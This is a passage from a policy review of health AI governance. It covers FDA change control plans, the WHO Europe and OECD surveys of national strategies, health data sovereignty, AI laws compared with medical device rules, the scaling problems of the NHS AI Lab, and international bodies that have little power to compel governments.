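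| One radiologist confirms the diagnoses instead of two | Probably | The company did not follow its protocol |
| The software also detects collapsed lungs | Yes | The plan does not include this function |
| A new version gives results directly to patients | Yes | The plan does not cover the new users or the risks to them |

The requirements would offer little protection if a company could choose which results counted after seeing them. This is the reason for the outcome in the third case, which may seem harsh because the new model finds more pneumonia.

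The collapsed lung case follows one of the FDA's examples, in which software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Under the plan, the developer can retrain the software and extend it to new X-ray machines. But the developer needs a new application to add detection of collapsed lungs, even though the new function uses the same images and is as accurate as the old one.

The version of FDA's rules that Morley and colleagues described included changes to a product's intended use. The current rules are narrower and require every change to stay within the original intended use. A company that departs from its plan risks both delay and legal action by FDA, including seizure of the product.

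These plans only partly meet recommendation 10. They give the developer clear duties when it retrains and updates a model, but they do not by themselves require a hospital to tell the developer that it has bought a new scanner. They also suit yearly retraining better than continuous learning. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it advises companies to discuss them with the agency first and to limit what the software can change. It has not settled its approach to generative AI either. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess and monitor medical devices that use it.

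### Few American products have a plan

FDA's current guidance dates from August 2025 and keeps the three parts of a plan: the changes, the methods and the assessment of their impact. It also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

Most companies have not used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers to using the plans have not been identified.

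The low figure does not prove that the mechanism has failed. FDA issued its final guidance on change control plans for AI devices only in December 2024, and a company that expects no significant changes doesn't need a plan. Among radiology products, 22 of the 34 with a plan were cleared in 2025, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. The extra work may also put companies off. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) warns that a plan takes time to prepare and may delay a product's launch, and suggests that companies could wait and submit the plan with their first application for a change.

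Hospitals can't learn enough about these plans from the published information. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring of a product's performance or the drop in performance that would lead the developer to retrain the model. A hospital using the pneumonia software therefore wouldn't know when to expect the company to act. Officials in the 2022 study had wanted more openness than this.

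### Adoption in other countries

In October 2023, the British medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) and its US and Canadian counterparts jointly published five principles in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (MHRA, 2023). Singapore followed in December 2024 with a similar Change Management Program, according to Leal, Zheng and colleagues' *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health* (2026).

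The IMDRF document, published in August 2026, extends this work to a wider group of regulators. Plans that follow it set clear limits on changes, manage risks, rest on evidence, inform users and cover the product's whole life. This is close to the international coordination that Morley and colleagues wanted, but the document is not binding. Some countries do not accept such plans, and those that do may disagree about which changes need an application. The pneumonia company might therefore have to write different plans for different markets, duplicating work in a way that common rules were supposed to prevent.

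Regulation of medical AI is less developed in countries with fewer resources. Leal and colleagues report that India, one of the members represented in the focus group, still has no specific criteria for classifying adaptive AI devices. Zambia regulates medical software under its general device rules and has not yet issued guidance on AI.

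## What later surveys and document comparisons found

Later, larger studies confirm most of the gaps that officials described to Morley and colleagues: unclear responsibility, uneven data systems, and AI products that rarely get beyond a trial. These studies also cover poorer countries, which the interviews did not include. They offer less support for the hope that governments would close the gaps together, because most countries have kept writing their own rules.

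### Data systems before oversight

The broadest evidence comes from a 60-question survey sent to all 53 member states of the WHO's European Region, which stretches from Iceland to Central Asia. Fifty answered between June 2024 and March 2025, and Adib, Letchford and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region*. Only three of the ten governments in the 2022 interviews belong to the region (Italy, the Netherlands and, as part of the United Kingdom, Wales), so the survey mostly tests the earlier findings on new countries.

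| What the government has | States (of 50) | States still developing it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that controls access to health data | 34 | Not reported |
| Health data hub | 33 | Not reported |
| General AI strategy covering several sectors | 33 | 8 |
| Ethical guidelines on AI, for health or for all sectors | 14 | Not reported |
| Agency that monitors AI in health care | 12 | 13 |
| Policy on how people can complain about AI | 5 | Not reported |
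| AI strategy specifically for health | 4 | 7 |
| Liability standards for AI, or guidance on applying existing ones | 4 | Not reported |

About two-thirds of the states have organised their health data, but only a quarter have an agency that monitors AI in hospitals. In the 2022 study, all ten governments had an organisation responsible for digital health. Both results can be true, because a digital health agency can run electronic records without checking AI products. But the 2022 result probably made oversight look more complete than it was.

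The liability figure confirms what officials told Morley and colleagues about unclear responsibility. If a hospital's software misses a case of pneumonia and a doctor who trusted it sends the patient home, a court could apply ordinary negligence law. But in most of these countries, neither the doctor nor the developer has official guidance on who would be at fault. Adib and colleagues point out that doctors may also worry about being blamed for ignoring the software, which could affect how much they rely on it.

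The survey's terms were loose enough for governments to interpret differently, and the answers depended on how much each national coordinator and the experts they consulted knew. These weaknesses may explain why ten states reported developing new health-specific laws on AI, but only four reported having issued specific legislation to govern AI in health. Another 32 either had no policies on AI in health or were unsure whether they had any, and the published figure does not separate the two. The WHO team did check answers against documents and followed up with coordinators when something was unclear.

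Having a data hub is also less of an achievement than the count of 33 suggests, because the hubs differ in what they hold. Nearly all hold records of hospital stays, but only five hold genetic data. Most would be of little use to a developer building a cancer model that needs data on patients' mutations.

The region's poorer countries were further behind in developing AI strategies. All seven western European states had a general AI strategy, but none of the four Central Asian states did, though three were writing one. Adib and colleagues do not report whether any company has exploited such differences, so their survey adds no direct evidence of ethics dumping.

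### National strategies and the OECD checklist

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, reached similar conclusions from policy documents and earlier surveys. Its *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that seven members (18%) have a strategy or action plan for AI in health, seven have an oversight body for it, and one has national legislation on it.

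The seven strategies belong to Finland, France, Ireland, South Korea, Norway, Spain and the United States. Five of these countries are in the WHO's European Region, where a survey by Adib and colleagues counted only four health AI strategies. Ireland published its strategy in 2026, after the survey closed, so at least part of the difference reflects recent progress.

All seven governments plan to train staff, protect citizens' rights and improve health data, but they give much less attention to products already in use. Only France's strategy fully covers continuous assessment of these products, while Ireland's and Spain's cover it in part. A health service could follow most of these strategies and still not notice that its pneumonia software had become less accurate. Coverage of information sharing between countries is also uneven. France and Norway cover it fully, Finland and Ireland cover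 it in part, and the other three do not cover it.

Earlier evidence on rich countries is consistent with this. *AI maturity in health care* (2023) examined government documents from ten OECD countries and placed most of them at "Emerging", the second level of its scale. The researchers chose these countries because they were active on AI, so the average OECD member was probably less advanced.

The OECD also confirms the officials' complaint that AI models stay in the laboratory. Every member country it interviewed uses AI somewhere in its health system. But even in medical imaging, which along with administration is where health AI has developed most, only 10% of applications operate on a national scale.

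In response, the OECD wrote a checklist of 42 questions for policy makers. It is more specific than the 13 recommendations of 2022, with questions on who pays for an AI product, who is liable for harm, and whether anyone measures its effects after it goes on sale. But the OECD does not prescribe answers, so a government could complete the checklist without changing anything. The Global Digital Health Partnership commissioned the 2022 study and helped develop the checklist, so the overlap between the two lists is weak evidence that either is right.

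The OECD repeats the argument that needless differences between countries' rules waste small companies' time and money, again without estimating how much. Its remedy is more cautious than the 2022 study's. It wants countries to choose data standards that are compatible in the most important areas, such as direct care and clinical trials, and accepts that they will not all choose the same ones. This aim is more realistic because a hospital could read a foreign patient's record without its government having to replace existing systems.

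### Health data as a national asset

Morley and colleagues hoped that international standards would let researchers use other countries' health data and link it with other data, such as air quality measurements, to study causes of disease outside the clinic. Since then, many governments have focused on keeping control of their data.

Leal and colleagues compared laws, strategies and other documents from Brazil, China, India, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, Vietnam and Zambia. Governments in these countries are investing in national health data systems to support AI, but also to depend less on foreign digital platforms and keep control of sensitive information about their populations. Leal and colleagues describe this as a trend towards "digital sovereignty".

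Countries take different approaches to health data. China treats data as a strategic resource comparable to energy, and is connecting health platforms at national, provincial, municipal and county level. Singapore runs secure environments where researchers can analyse data. India, the United Kingdom and the United States rely more on common standards that let separate organisations exchange records. Vietnam is still introducing electronic records across the country. Zambia is concentrating on electricity and broadband for its health facilities, which need reliable power before rules for adaptive algorithms are of much use to them.

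The choice of countries limits how far these results apply. Six of the eight belong to a network of regulators run by HealthAI, a Geneva organisation that promotes responsible AI in health, and the researchers added China and the United States because of their influence. Leal leads HealthAI's policy work, and the comparison builds on one of the organisation's reports. Countries that join such a network are probably more interested in governing health AI than most. Still, the selection includes Zambia, Vietnam and India, so it gives some evidence about the kind of country that the 2022 interviews missed.

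The easier access hoped for in 2022 is still possible under this trend, because a government can keep records on its own computers and let approved researchers from abroad analyse them there. National control also makes ethics dumping harder, and Morley and colleagues themselves called health data an asset and wanted the public to receive fair value for it. But a government that builds a data system to reduce its dependence on foreign companies has a reason to favour domestic ones, so a start-up from a small country could struggle to get access abroad. Leal and colleagues did not examine how often countries accept or refuse foreign applicants, so the size of this effect is unknown.

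The European Union has gone furthest towards sharing health data across borders. Its European Health Data Space, which became law in 2025, aims to standardise health records and let member states exchange them securely for care and research. Cross-border access is therefore advancing where countries already share a legislature and courts. This is encouraging for researchers in Italy but offers little to Uruguay or Saudi Arabia, which also took part in the 2022 interviews.

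### General AI laws and medical device rules

Officials in 2022 wanted new regulation only where existing device rules could not deal with AI. Leal and colleagues show that some governments have since passed general AI laws that cover health along with other sectors, while others leave health AI to their medical regulators.

The difference matters to a company that sells software for detecting pneumonia:

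- In the European Union, the software has to satisfy both the AI Act, which treats it as high-risk, and the Medical Device Regulation. The organisations that certify devices were already short of capacity, so the second set of checks could cause delays.
- In South Korea, the Digital Medical Products Act takes precedence over the general AI law wherever it specifically covers a requirement.
- In Vietnam, a general technology law puts AI into the high-risk category by default if it performs clinical functions that affect patients' outcomes.
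- In the United States and the United Kingdom, the company deals mainly with the existing device regulator, which applies its own approach to AI.

South Korea's solution addresses the complaint in the 2022 interviews that policies did not fit together, and it shows that a country can fix this problem alone. But the company now has to understand four arrangements, and a clear rule in South Korea does not simplify the EU's. Governments may be reducing confusion within their own countries while the differences between countries grow.

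Several countries have also set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under real conditions while the regulator watches. Leal and colleagues give examples from Britain, Singapore and India. Sandboxes could provide some of the evidence that officials wanted as a more flexible alternative to randomised trials. They can show, for example, whether software works with a hospital's systems, but without a comparison group they are a poor way to find out whether patients do better.

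### Why the Lab's own products struggled

The NHS AI Lab had an unusually good chance to build the deployment pipeline that the 2022 study recommended, because it worked with a national health service and had considerable funds. However, *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* puts its funding from 2019 to 2024 at £143.5 million, below the £250 million that NHSX had reported.

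In *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence*, Mozaffar, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain why so few products spread. They use the same documents and interviews as the earlier evaluation of the Lab, so their paper does not independently confirm it. They also observed meetings and studied ten of the 86 projects that received the Lab's AI award, all ten of which had reached real-world testing or wider use.

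They identify 15 obstacles that reinforced one another. The Lab paid for pilots, but companies could not see how a successful pilot would lead to a sale, and an adviser said that "scale has been an afterthought". One supplier could not market its product until it had signed a commercial agreement with the NHS, which it expected to take about two years. Another kept providing its product to hospitals for free after the pilot, because no commercial arrangement was ready and it seemed a shame to switch the product off.

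Responsibility was also split. One public body checks whether a product is safe, another checks whether it is worth its cost, and individual hospitals decide whether to buy it. Many hospitals lacked staff who could judge AI products, yet each wanted to do its own evaluation. Companies resented repeating the work, but one NHS interviewee thought the hospitals might be right to require it, and the Watson studies also suggest this. A sensible compromise would be for hospitals to share the main evidence on a product and test locally only what is likely to differ, such as the scanners and the mix of patients.

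This evidence confirms what officials said in 2020 about money, skills and unclear procedures, and adds a problem that received less attention then, the commercial terms on which a public health service buys AI. It also weakens the recommendation. If a well-funded national laboratory could not build a reliable pipeline, advising other governments to have one is not much help without explaining how to overcome these obstacles. The OECD nevertheless cites the Lab as an example of good practice in working with industry. The Lab may deserve that for helping companies test their products, but several of its suppliers found the next step very difficult.

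Mozaffar and colleagues had some protection against bias but were not fully independent. NHS England commissioned the work, and the Lab's leaders supplied the first list of people to interview, though the researchers found others through their own contacts. The ten case studies leave out projects that failed early. The researchers also did not compare England with a country that had no such laboratory, so they cannot show how many products would have reached patients without the Lab.

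They found that fragmented decision-making had held the products back, but warned that too much central control could slow decisions, discourage local experiments and tie the health service to a few suppliers. Morley and colleagues had expected common rules to protect health services from that dependence.

### International bodies with little power

The focus group run by the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union was the most promising candidate for the international body that participants wanted in 2022. In 2023 it became the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which the two agencies now lead with the World Intellectual Property Organization.

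The initiative develops technical standards and policy guidance, helps countries share knowledge and data, and supports decisions about whether to introduce AI products. This may strengthen countries' abilities, but the initiative cannot make a government follow its guidance. Adib and colleagues class the WHO's ethical principles for health AI as "supersoft", which is weaker than ordinary non-binding guidelines.

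HealthAI's network has a more practical advantage, because its members are the regulators who approve or reject products. If the British regulator finds a fault in an AI device, it could warn its Zambian counterpart, which has far fewer resources. But HealthAI cannot order a regulator to withdraw the device or accept another regulator's approval, because the legal powers stay with each national regulator.

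The European Union's arrangement is the only one described here that can compel countries to act, and it binds only EU members. More forums may appear. Leal and colleagues mention the World Data Organization, a non-governmental body established in Beijing in 2026 that aims to narrow the data gap between richer and poorer countries. Each new forum may be useful to its members, but a regulator with a small staff cannot take part in all of them.

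*Mapping National Governance of AI for Health* (Wang, George and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a review by the WHO and Peking University that should give a fuller picture of national rules. The researchers found 21,278 records in academic databases and another 972 items elsewhere, and kept 149. They set no limits on language or on countries' income, whereas Morley and colleagues had read only papers in English. The protocol was published in July 2026 and contains no findings about the policies themselves. The researchers had planned to finish extracting the data by June.

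They will compare the policies with 25 principles and record how thoroughly each policy deals with each principle. If a government merely declares that hospitals should monitor AI, it will get partial credit. To get full credit, it must add practical details, such as who does the monitoring and how. This should help to distinguish plans for real oversight from good intentions, but a government may not do what it promises in its policies.

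Wang and colleagues also write that "multiple reviews" confirm the absence of internationally recognised mechanisms for governing health AI, but they cite only the 2022 study. Morley and colleagues stated this as background and did not set out to test it. The claim also needs updating, since device regulators from several countries have now agreed principles for approving changes to AI products in advance. There is still no binding worldwide mechanism.

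Karpathakis and Morley, two of the 2022 authors, have since put more emphasis on what governments must build domestically. In *A Justifiable Investment in AI for Healthcare* (2024), they and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that members of the Global Digital Health Partnership were not yet getting a high return on their spending on health AI. They blamed this mainly on too little investment in the infrastructure AI needs to work in practice, and warned that enthusiasm for health AI could collapse if the imbalance continued. England's experience supports their argument if infrastructure includes contracts and skilled buyers as well as computers and data.
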